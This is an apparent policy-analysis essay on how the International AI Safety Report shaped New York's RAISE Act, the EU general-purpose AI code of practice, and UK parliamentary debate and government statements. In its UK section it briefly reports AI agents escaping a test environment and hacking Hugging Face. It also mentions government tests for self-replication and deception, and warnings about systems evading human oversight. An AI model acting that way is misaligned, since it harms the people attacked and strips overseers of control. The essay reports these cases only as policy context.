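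The timing is consistent with the Report being the source, and the addition was in an operative provision that determined what developers had to test. But the drafters could have found the idea elsewhere, since OpenAI had announced o3's results itself and inference scaling was one of the most widely discussed developments in AI that winter. There is no public explanation of why the sponsors added the item. If the item was twice as likely to appear in a bill whose drafters had used the Report as in one whose drafters had not, a starting chance of 5% that they had used it would rise to just under 10%. These figures are guesses, but the evidence would have to be much stronger to make the Report the likely source.

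The second addition, on evading control, matches one of the Report's main risks. However, very similar wording appeared in the July draft of SB 53, so legislators in the two states probably borrowed from each other or from a shared source.

The amended Act kept neither addition in this form. It has no such list of tests, and like California's law, it treats evading control as one of the ways a model can pose a catastrophic risk. Its threshold for a frontier model, also like California's, leaves out the computing used to run the model.

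### From the June version to the final law

The sponsors and the governor changed the bill a good deal between its introduction and the final law:

| Provision | Bill of March 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers the law's concern | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | Same | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
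| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine (first violation; later ones) | 5%; 15% of the cost of computing used in training | $10 million; $30 million | $1 million; $3 million |
| Legislative findings | None | None | Ten |

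Copying from California explains most of the table's last column. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, wrote that after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Hochul pushed its sponsors to bring the text closer to California's SB 53. She gave no public explanation, but Phillips-Robins and Singer thought she probably did so because SB 53's approach seemed less vulnerable to industry opposition.

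As in California, the evidence dilemma could explain why the final law requires disclosure but does not ban the release of risky models. It would not explain why the sponsors removed the audits, which they had done by June. Outside audits can provide evidence about a developer's safety practices, so legislators following the Report's reasoning would have had more reason to keep them than to drop them. The Report also contains no guidance on fines, which Hochul and the sponsors cut by 90%.

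In their December release, the sponsors presented the fines as an increase because the maximum for repeat violations was higher than the $1 million in SB 53. They also pointed to an incident-reporting deadline shorter than California's 15 days, and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers' fees will fund. The deadline was already in the March bill. The fines and the new office are choices about administration and enforcement that the Report leaves to governments.

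The new office could use the International AI Safety Report in future, though the Act does not require it to. The office can create new transparency requirements by regulation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report covering developments relevant to the law's purposes and any updates to the law it recommends. If officials relied on a future edition of the International AI Safety Report when writing a regulation, it could affect what developers are required to do without another vote in the legislature.

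### The ten findings

The bills of March and June 2025 had no findings, and so no obvious place to cite research. On 6 January 2026, Bores introduced the amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which opens with ten findings, most of them the same as California's. Bengio and colleagues published the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report four weeks later, so only the earlier editions and the two Key Updates could have informed the bill as introduced.

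Two of the findings are about the strengths of New York's AI industry and the benefits of the technology. Most of the others state that transparency increases public trust and accountability, that companies' voluntary disclosures are too inconsistent, or that the state needs prompt reports of serious incidents. The third finding contains the phrase "a robust and transparent evidence environment", which comes from the California Report by way of SB 53. The phrase is at most weakly linked to the evidence dilemma, because the California working group also drew on other papers for its ideas about generating evidence.

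New York's seventh finding adapts a sentence from SB 53. It keeps the wording up to "catastrophic risks" but omits SB 53's list of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which is the part of the sentence that came from the Report. The companion bill in the New York State Senate has the same shortened sentence.

The sponsors had quoted a longer form of that list in a press release less than three weeks earlier, so they must have known about it. They may have thought it unnecessary, since the definition of catastrophic risk a few paragraphs later covers similar dangers, or the governor's office may have wanted shorter findings. Either way, they had a suitable place to cite the Report and did not. This fits symbolic use well, because the Report helped the sponsors argue for a law but they did not need it to write one.

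### Other states and Congress

Copying between states will make the Report's influence on later laws harder to judge. Phillips-Robins and Singer reported in February 2026 that legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlap with SB 53. A legislator who copies California's findings in full will reproduce the Report's list of dangers, perhaps without knowing where it came from, while one who starts from New York's findings will not. The list's presence in a new bill would therefore be better evidence of which state's law the drafters used than of whether they had read the Report.

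Most state AI bills are not about frontier models. In March 2025, MultiState was tracking 781 AI bills in 47 states, on subjects such as mental health chatbots and, in Minnesota, apps that create fake nude images of real people. The Report offers better evidence for some of these bills than for the RAISE Act, since the 2025 edition treats non-consensual intimate imagery as a well-established harm.

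In May 2025, Republicans in Congress threatened the RAISE Act by proposing to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years. In *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), the bill's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, objected that this ignored "repeated warnings from scientists, engineers, and international bodies". They did not name or link to the Report, though it would have been an obvious example. They linked instead to a University of Oxford news item about a warning from leading experts before the Seoul summit, and to an Anthropic essay in favour of regulation. They began to cite the Report only a month later, when the duties in their bill were already settled.

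That attempt to block state laws failed, as did another later in the year. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national standard for reporting and disclosure by AI companies. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority to override state laws. A federal standard could still matter in New York, because the state's new office may let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Federal officials would then decide what many developers must report. The administration declined to back the 2026 edition of the Report, so it is unlikely to cite the Report in such a rule, even if its officials rely on some of the same research.

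## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union settled its main AI law, the AI Act, too early for the Report to shape it. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before the interim edition came out. However, the Act left much of the detail on general-purpose AI to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote between October 2024 and July 2025. They could consult the interim edition from the start and the 2025 edition for about the last five months.

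In their second draft, the experts cited the interim edition as one of the sources for their list of risks that companies must assess. The final version of the code's safety and security chapter does not mention the Report.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for providers of general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California.

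Companies do not have to sign the code. The duties come from the Act, and the code sets out one way to meet them. The chairs and vice-chairs, the experts who led the work, expected the systemic risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they meant. All three companies signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

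The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires more of the companies that sign it than the American laws do. Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. It must explain its reasoning to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that these requirements go "far beyond current industry practices".

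The list of risks determines what every signatory has to test for, so if the Report shaped that list, it also affected what companies do.

### A citation in the second draft

In November 2024, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) listed six systemic risks in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. They did not cite the Report in support of the list. They also asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

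They answered the question themselves in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), on which they took comments until 15 January 2025, two weeks before the 2025 edition of the Report came out. One of their criteria, which they called "coverage", was that major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognise the risk. They gave four examples:

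- the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed through their Hiroshima Process;
- the interim edition of the Report;
- the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI;
- an OECD paper on the future risks and benefits of AI.

The chairs wrote that they had used these criteria to create the list. No sponsor of an American bill was as direct about how the Report was used. One passage in the second draft only encouraged signatories to use the criteria when looking for further risks, but another committed them to doing so. If the commitment had survived, a company deciding whether to assess an unlisted risk would have had to consider whether documents such as the interim edition recognised it. This is the closest the Report came to having a function in the operative part of a European text.

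The citation is weaker evidence about how the chairs chose the original list. Five of the six risks from November stayed on the list in some form as separate entries, and the sixth, automated AI research, became part of the entry on loss of control. The criteria may have guided the chairs from the start, as the chairs said, or the chairs may have used them later to give a neater account of choices they had already made. The Act also calls for codes of practice to take "international approaches" into account, so by naming four of them the chairs showed that they had done what the law required. This would be an example of Boswell's legitimising function, in which an organisation cites expertise to show that it is doing its job properly.

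Even if the chairs did apply the coverage criterion, they did not need the Report to do so. Coverage was one of several considerations, along with how fast a harm could spread, whether it could be reversed, and whether companies could assess it. The G7's code of conduct alone covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. The other three documents would probably have supported much the same list without the interim edition.

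In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) told companies looking for further risks to consider "state-of-the-art research" and the views of experts, but that measure did not specify which research or which experts. The draft also called for companies' criteria for acceptable risk to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or "groups of experts". The Report was written by such a group, but it describes practices without endorsing any.

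The citation was gone by July. In the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues say only that the list takes account of "international approaches" and refer to the relevant parts of the Act. They kept the criteria about speed, chain reactions and irreversibility but dropped the one on coverage without giving a reason. The chapter does name some outside work, including a RAND report on protecting model weights, so the chairs had no general rule against citing it. They may have had less need to justify the list once the consultation was over. The interim edition was also out of date by then, but they could have cited its successor.

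### The two lists of risks

The final chapter divides risks into two levels. Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks. Companies must also draw on a wider list of examples when they consider what else their model might do. Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the Act's opening statement of reasons, contains an earlier list. The table compares all three:

| Risk in the Report's 2025 edition | Recital 110 of the AI Act | Final safety and security chapter |
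|---|---|---|
| Fake content that harms individuals | Partly, as illegal or false content | Wider list |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Partly, as disinformation | Specified |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Specified |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Yes, with radiological and nuclear risks | Specified, with radiological and nuclear risks |
| Reliability | As a factor that affects other risks | As a source of other risks |
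| Bias | Yes | Wider list |
| Loss of control | Yes | Specified |
| Labour market | Only as "economic security" | Only as "economic security", in the wider list |
| Global divide in AI research and development | No | No |
| Market concentration | No | Partly, as "concentration of power", in the wider list |
| Environment | No | Wider list |
| Privacy | Yes | Wider list |
| Copyright | No | No, but the code has a separate copyright chapter |

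All four specified risks have at least a partial counterpart in the recital, which lawmakers finished before any edition of the Report existed. None of the risks in the Report but not the recital became a specified risk. Two of them have other obvious sources in the Act, which lists environmental protection among its aims and has its own rules on copyright. Where the Report and the recital describe a risk differently, the chairs tended to follow the recital. For example, they included radiological and nuclear weapons, while the Report's section covers biological and chemical ones.

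The wording of the first draft also suggests that it drew on recital 110. The draft's entry on discrimination refers to "individuals, communities, or societies", a phrase that CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) repeats in summarising the recital. The draft's entry on weapons lists their development, design, acquisition and use, as the recital does. The recital took most of this language from the G7's code of conduct, dated 30 October 2023, three days before the UK commissioned the Report.

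Some of the first draft's headings, however, look more like the Report's than the recital's. The recital uses "offensive cyber capabilities" and "issues of control", while the first draft and the interim edition both use "cyber offence" and "loss of control". The first draft also describes the weapons category as "dual-use science risks", the title of the interim edition's section on the subject. The chairs may therefore have put the Act's definitions under the Report's headings, though a change of heading does not alter what a company has to do. But a British government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit had also covered dual-use science and loss of control, and it could have influenced both texts.

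The second draft's list of additional risks is better evidence of the Report's influence. It includes "single points of failures", which arise when a whole system depends on only a few models. The interim edition makes the same argument in a section on market concentration and single points of failure, while the recital has nothing similar. The chairs also cited the interim edition a page earlier. The term is common in engineering, but these facts together make it fairly likely that the item came from the Report. The item would only have required companies to consider the risk, and the final chapter includes just the vaguer "concentration of power".

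The chairs grouped risks by what they threaten, such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, because the Act defines systemic risk that way. They did not adopt the Report's division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

### What happened to discrimination

The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, but the chairs removed it from the third. CDT, a civil liberties group, objected that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights and that recital 110 names discrimination and threats to privacy.

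The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report would have supported keeping discrimination among the risks that companies must assess, since it treated bias and privacy violations as better established than hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The code's chairs nevertheless required companies to assess the less certain dangers and left discrimination and privacy to a wider list of risks. California's legislators made a similar choice in SB 53.

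The choice has a reasonable legal explanation. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities, but much weaker models can also discriminate or leak personal data. On this reading, good evidence that a harm already occurs may count against including it, because the harm does not depend on the most advanced capabilities. Whether or not the chairs read the law correctly, they do not seem to have based the compulsory list on the Report's assessment of the evidence.

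### People who worked on both

The code and the Report have more senior people in common than any other two documents discussed so far, except the Report and the UN panel's. Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards while chairing the Report. Daniel Privitera, one of the three main authors on the Report's 2025 edition, was a vice-chair of the same working group. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance, was a senior adviser to the 2025 edition. All three were among the nine people who led the code's safety and security chapter. Two of the experts responsible for the rest of the code had also contributed to the 2025 edition, Rishi Bommasani as a writer and Nuria Oliver as a member of the Expert Advisory Panel.

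The two projects also overlapped in time. The chairs began work on the code in October 2024, and the Report's experts kept writing until 5 December, so Bengio and Privitera were working on the first draft of the code and the 2025 edition of the Report in the same weeks. They knew most of the Report's contents well before it was published on 29 January 2025, so it could have influenced their work on the code before that date. Ideas could also have passed from the code to the Report.

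This overlap makes influence plausible but very hard to measure. Bengio had been warning publicly about loss of control since 2023, and would probably have raised it with the other chairs even if the UK had never commissioned the Report. Two years of reviewing evidence may have made his advice better informed, but the drafts cannot show that. The chairs explained their changes publicly, but for those on how companies should identify risks, they mentioned only readers' requests for clarification and did not say which chair proposed what.

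Another working group, led by Matthias Samwald, identified the risks, so Bengio was also not in charge of the list, although the leaders of all three safety groups put their names to the chapter. They had to take account of comments from companies, campaigners and governments, including 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The AI Office gave them legal advice. An idea that Bengio brought from the Report would therefore have needed support from others to survive three rounds of revision.

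### Two later additions

The Report's influence is more likely to be found in the rules on computing power used after training. In March 2025, the chairs added a recital to the third draft stating that companies should take account of "the computing resources available at inference time", meaning when a trained model is working on a problem. The corresponding recitals in the second draft had not mentioned this. The 2025 edition of the Report, with Bengio's opening note on the same subject, was published between the two drafts.

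The final chapter then made the idea part of companies' commitments. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a model that has become materially more capable because it can use more computing power when answering. They also list the computing power used in answering among the ways to decide when a company should run extra tests.

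New York's legislators made a similar addition to the RAISE Act that spring, but the link to the Report is closer in Europe because Bengio both wrote the note and helped lead the code's drafting. The note's influence is still far from proven. The chairs, like New York's drafters, could have taken the idea from OpenAI's announcement of o3's results, and the code's second draft already listed access to computational power among the sources of risk. The addition most likely came from the same events that prompted Bengio's note, and the chairs would probably have made it without the note.

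The other addition, a recital on the precautionary principle, is about acting on incomplete evidence. The chairs introduced it in the second draft and kept it in the final chapter. They described the principle as especially important for risks that no one can yet fully assess from the scientific data. The recital addresses the same problem as the evidence dilemma, and the chairs wrote it while Bengio was finishing the edition that made that phrase well known.

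However, the precautionary principle has been part of the EU's treaties since the 1990s, and the recital refers to the relevant article. The principle also resolves the evidence dilemma, because a policymaker who accepts it has already decided that weak evidence can justify early action. The Report leaves that decision open. European lawyers know the principle well, so the chairs did not need the Report in order to include it, and they did not use the phrase "evidence dilemma".

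### How the Report could be used from now on

In a note to the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the criteria and the list of risks might fit better in its own guidelines, because the Act's definition of systemic risk must mean the same thing for companies that do not sign the code as for those that do. The list stayed in the code. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines mainly cover which models and companies are subject to the rules, and they rely heavily on amounts of computing power, for which the Report recommends no figures.

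A measure in the final chapter could give the Report a formal role. When signatories list possible risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, from a scientific panel that advises on the Act, and from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of such an initiative. If the AI Office endorsed the Report too, every signatory would have to consider its relevant findings. Neither California nor New York has a comparable rule.

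Companies can also use the Report without any endorsement. The chapter requires them to gather evidence that does not depend on testing their own model, and suggests literature reviews as one method. A company assessing cyber offence could start with the 2026 edition, but would also need more recent evidence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, that edition found that criminals and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI, but that AI systems were not yet carrying out cyberattacks entirely on their own.

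Companies send their full risk assessments to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A search of public documents could therefore miss cases in which the Report affected a company's decision about a model.

The code's drafters will have another chance to cite the Report when they next revise the code. In their statement, the chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. They also warned the European Commission that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI and working out how they affected the office's work, and they proposed a new foresight unit. They did not suggest that the office use the Report in the meantime, although the Report's chair was one of them.

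## The United Kingdom's Parliament and government

The UK has done more than any other country to produce the Report, but it has no law on frontier models that the Report could have shaped. Labour promised one before it won the general election of July 2024. By December 2026 its ministers had not introduced a bill, and the business secretary was arguing against one. The evidence of the Report's use in the UK therefore consists mostly of speeches, letters and briefings.

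This evidence is harder to interpret than the American citations. Ministers would probably praise a report their own government commissioned whether or not it had changed their minds, so their praise is very weak evidence of its influence. Cases where they don't mention the report are more informative than usual, because one would expect a government with its own scientific review to cite it when explaining AI risks to Parliament.

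Nobody appears to have published a count of the Report's mentions in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. A search would have to account for the Report's changes of name and for members who cite Bengio without naming the Report. Individual exchanges can show what members wanted from the Report, but not how often they used it.

### Ministers and the first two editions

Saqib Bhatti, a technology minister in the Conservative government, summarised the interim edition for the Commons on 23 May 2024, the week after it came out. He told members that malicious actors could use AI for disinformation, fraud and scams, and that future systems might disrupt the labour market and concentrate economic power (*AI Seoul Summit*, House of Commons, 2024). He added that every method of assessing a model's risks had limitations, and that experts disagreed even about what AI could already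 do. He described the evidence more fairly than the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act did a year later, but he left biological weapons and loss of control out of his summary, and raised similar dangers only when describing what ministers had agreed in Seoul.

The summary was part of a longer list of things the government had done, including the AI Safety Institute's first tests and safety commitments from 16 companies. Bhatti stressed that Britain had provided the secretariat and that the experts had finished in six months, while IPCC reports take five to seven years. He did not name any British policy that the findings had changed. This use of the report is close to Boswell's legitimising function, except that the government was claiming credit for producing the research as well as for using it.

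Chris Bryant, who replied for Labour, cited the Report's chair, Bengio. He called Bengio the government's own AI adviser and said Bengio thought more regulatory measures were obviously needed. That was Bengio's personal opinion, which the Report's mandate kept out of the text. It was probably more useful to Bryant than any finding in the interim edition, because he could accuse ministers of ignoring an expert they had chosen.

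Bryant then said a Labour government would require the most powerful AI companies to report to the government before training models above a capability threshold, test those models for safety, and protect information about them. This list probably did not come from the interim edition, because Bryant had just asked why Britain had not taken even the steps in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on their training, security and safety tests.

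Bhatti did not respond to the point about Bengio. He said that the government had given regulators £10 million and would "not be afraid to legislate when the time is right".

Labour won the election six weeks later, and its ministers gave much the same answer. In February 2026 Lord Leong told the House of Lords that the government would "legislate where necessary", but carefully and without stifling innovation. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Two full editions of the International AI Safety Report had come out since Bhatti's speech. The government's answer would probably have changed more if it had depended mainly on the report's findings.

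On 29 January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, sent a copy of the 2025 edition to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and promised to place another in the library of each House. In his covering letter, Kyle (2025) began with the "AI blueprint" for economic growth that he and the prime minister had announced earlier that month. He then explained that the edition made no policy recommendations and was meant as evidence for policymakers "globally". He mentioned neither the law his party had promised nor what British policymakers would do with the edition.

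The blueprint was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy paper. Kyle launched it in the Commons as part of a wider plan to grow the economy and rebuild public services, in a statement reproduced in John Whittingdale's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*. It came out before the 2025 edition of the report, but the report could still have influenced it. The interim edition had been public for months, and the report's secretariat worked in an institute that belonged to Kyle's department, so some officials could have known what the new edition contained. Publication dates are therefore weaker evidence against influence in Britain than elsewhere.

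### A question on publication day

The clearest use of the Report by a member of either House came on 3 February 2026, the day the 2026 edition was published. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government expected AI to surpass human capabilities and what this would mean for the country. Leong answered that some experts expected it by 2030, and that the AI Security Institute helped ministers understand the risks. Berger wanted independent testing of models before and after release, and asked when regulation would come.

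Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher who belongs to no party, then described the new edition to the House as a scientific assessment guided by 100 experts from 30 countries (Hansard, 2026). He said a key finding was that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated, and asked whether the minister agreed that it was time for an expert commission or working group to investigate what this might lead to. Under his proposal, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, would convene the group jointly.

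Leong replied that the government was taking "a proactive, evidence-led approach". He said the AI Security Institute was testing frontier models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception, and had carried out more than 30 such tests in the previous couple of months. He did not mention the Report and neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a commission.

Tarassenko was pressing the government to act, but he asked only for more investigation, which suits the Report better than a demand for a particular rule would. The Report did not recommend a commission, and he may well have already had the idea and used the new edition because it was that day's news. By October the government had an AI Taskforce, chaired by the science minister Lord Vallance and reporting to the prime minister, but no published source links it to Tarassenko's question.

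Leong's answer suggests why ministers seldom need the Report. The government has its own testing body, whose staff have examined models directly and whose results are more recent than anything in an annual review. Citing 30 tests the government has run is also a better reply for a minister under questioning than citing a report, because it describes something the government is doing.

Nobody in the exchange disputed Tarassenko's account of the findings. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, came closest when he said most experts expect artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all, but he did not direct this at the Report. Viscount Colville, another crossbencher, asked whether Britain might copy a Californian law that makes developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk. His description fits SB 53, but he named a different Californian act. Leong answered with plans for AI skills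 and support for small businesses.

### Members pressing for a law

Peers who want stricter rules have often relied on authorities other than the Report. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate by quoting the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones cited a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic had detected, and named Bengio among the researchers who had warned about control (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). In his reply, Leong referred to the MI5 warning and said that advanced AI now mattered to national security, the economy and public safety.

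A warning from MI5 has some advantages over the Report in such a debate, because it is short, comes from inside the British state, and is hard for a minister to dismiss as academic speculation. But the Report explains how an AI system might escape control, which a quotation from a security chief does not do.

The House of Lords Library, which prepares impartial briefings for peers, quoted the MI5 speech in a briefing and then used the 2025 edition of the Report to explain how loss of control could happen. This is a good example of conceptual use, because peers who read the briefing would have taken their understanding of the problem partly from the Report. The library's researchers also mistakenly wrote that the 30 countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned the Report.

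The proposals from peers and MPs owe more to campaigners. When Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked on 29 January 2026 about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, he thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). ControlAI also drafted the superintelligence bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The group then published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel. These efforts partly reflect the work of one organisation, so they are not entirely separate signs of concern in Parliament.

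Sobel's bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in the UK, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. He introduced it after the 2026 edition of the Report came out, so it could have drawn on that edition, but its central provision is a ban, and the Report has never recommended banning anything. The government opposes the bill, and few backbench MPs' bills become law even without such opposition, because Parliament gives them little time.

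### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, in which the new government set out its plans for legislation, contained a similar commitment. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), confirmed in October 2026 that no such legislation had followed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had instead given the government the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but the government had not yet used it.

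| Proposal | Latest edition at the time | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Holmes's AI bill, debated in March 2024 | None | Did not become law |
| Labour's promised law on the most powerful models, 2024 | Interim | Not introduced |
| Sobel's ban on superintelligence, September 2026 | 2026 | Opposed by the government |
| AI changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, October 2026 | 2026 | Under consideration |

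Lord Holmes, a Conservative, opened the main Lords debate on his AI bill on 22 March 2024 (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024), two months before the Report's interim edition was published, so nothing in the bill can have come from the Report. He was still calling for a cross-sector AI bill in June 2026, when he told the Lords that he could make the case for it in one word, "yes" (Hansard, 2026).

The Report is also unlikely to be the source of Labour's promise, since Bryant set out the policy only six days after the interim edition was published. The commitment then faded while the evidence became more detailed. In July 2025, Vallance answered a question about AI legislation by describing the AI Security Institute's work with companies (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A year later, in another exchange on AI legislation, the minister pointed to the same institute and to a "regulation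 for growth Bill" intended to help the economy benefit from AI.

In June 2026, a minister who was asked about the global governance of AI began by listing Britain's international work: the AI summits, the G7, the United Nations, and partnerships with other countries' AI institutes (Hansard, 2026). The minister did not mention the Report in that opening answer, although it is one of Britain's most visible contributions to this work.

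### What changed in the summer of 2026

The government's language became more urgent in September 2026, after AI agents had got out of control during several tests. In one case, agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face. On 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began a letter to Narayan with that incident. Three days later, Narayan gave Parliament a long written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He warned that capabilities advancing faster than the means of controlling them could pose "a significant risk to public safety and national security".

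Narayan did not mention the Report, although loss of control is one of its main subjects. For evidence on capabilities, he cited AI Security Institute tests published in May, which showed that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The 2026 edition came out too early to include these results or the summer's incidents. That is a good reason to lead with newer evidence, but it does not fully explain the omission, because he could have cited the Report to show that scientists had expected such failures.

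One possible explanation is that doing so would have been embarrassing, because a minister who says that experts warned of a danger in January 2025 can expect to be asked what the government did about it. Narayan may equally have thought that Parliament cared more about the incidents than about any review. No document supports either explanation.

In a second statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan announced measures that could change the law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, would strengthen the defences of essential services such as health, energy and water. He said the government was considering how the Bill's regime could better address the risk of losing control of AI, including how organisations might identify and report near misses. A duty to do so would be an operative provision and would produce the kind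 of early evidence the Report has long described as scarce.

The published record suggests that the incidents prompted the proposal. The 2026 edition had been available for eight months without prompting one, while the statement came about five weeks after Narayan described the incidents to Parliament. The wording does not suggest that the Report was the source either. The Cabinet Office's press release describes loss of control as occurring when "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This closely resembles the MI5 warning, and Bhatti had used similar words about the Seoul agreement in 2024. The 2025 edition of the Report uses the term for a more serious situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

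Influence through the Report's staff is harder to rule out. Narayan's statements relied on the AI Security Institute, which also houses the Report's secretariat. Staff who spent three years organising a review of AI risks may have passed on what they learned to colleagues who brief ministers. Only internal papers could show this, and the government has not published any.

### What select committees wanted

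Select committees, in which backbenchers examine the government's work, have asked for more than ministers have offered. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted on 18 November that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and listed ten gaps. For example, developers do not have to give the AI Security Institute access to their models or report serious incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a dangerous release. California's SB 53 already covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection, two of the ten gaps.

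The committee stated in its opening chapter that frontier AI "is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks". It cited answers from its own witnesses for this, although the 2026 edition of the Report would have been an obvious source. It took its figures on productivity from the OECD and its account of hostile actors from MI5. Committees usually prefer evidence they have gathered themselves, so these citations reveal little about what members thought of the Report. Still, a reader cannot use the committee's footnotes to trace its central claim to the Report, even if the witnesses had read every edition.

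The first item on the committee's list was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Bryant had asked in May 2024 how the thresholds agreed in Seoul would be drawn up and what legal force they would have, and MPs were still asking two and a half years later. The Report's mandate did not allow it to settle the matter.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for government action two months earlier, but on different grounds. The committee's members concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. The Report's 2026 edition has no separate sections on bias or privacy, so the Report had become less useful to the committee just as its members were finishing their work.

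### Whether the Report failed to persuade

A sceptic could conclude from this record that the Report has had little effect in the country best placed to use it.

One could object that counting laws is the wrong way to judge the Report's influence, because it assumes that good evidence must lead to regulation. The Report was meant to inform decisions, and a government can make an informed decision not to legislate. A minister who took seriously the 2026 edition's warning about premature intervention could reasonably prefer voluntary testing to a statute.

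The reply is right about the Report's purpose, but it is less convincing because ministers have mostly given other reasons for their decision. In September 2026 a government spokesperson accepted that existing rules might not always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. By 2 December ministers wanted international agreement first, and planned to seek it when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

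Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the fullest explanation in a BBC interview on 6 December. He rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models, arguing that US and Chinese companies develop most of them and that a British law might restrict access to their technology (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

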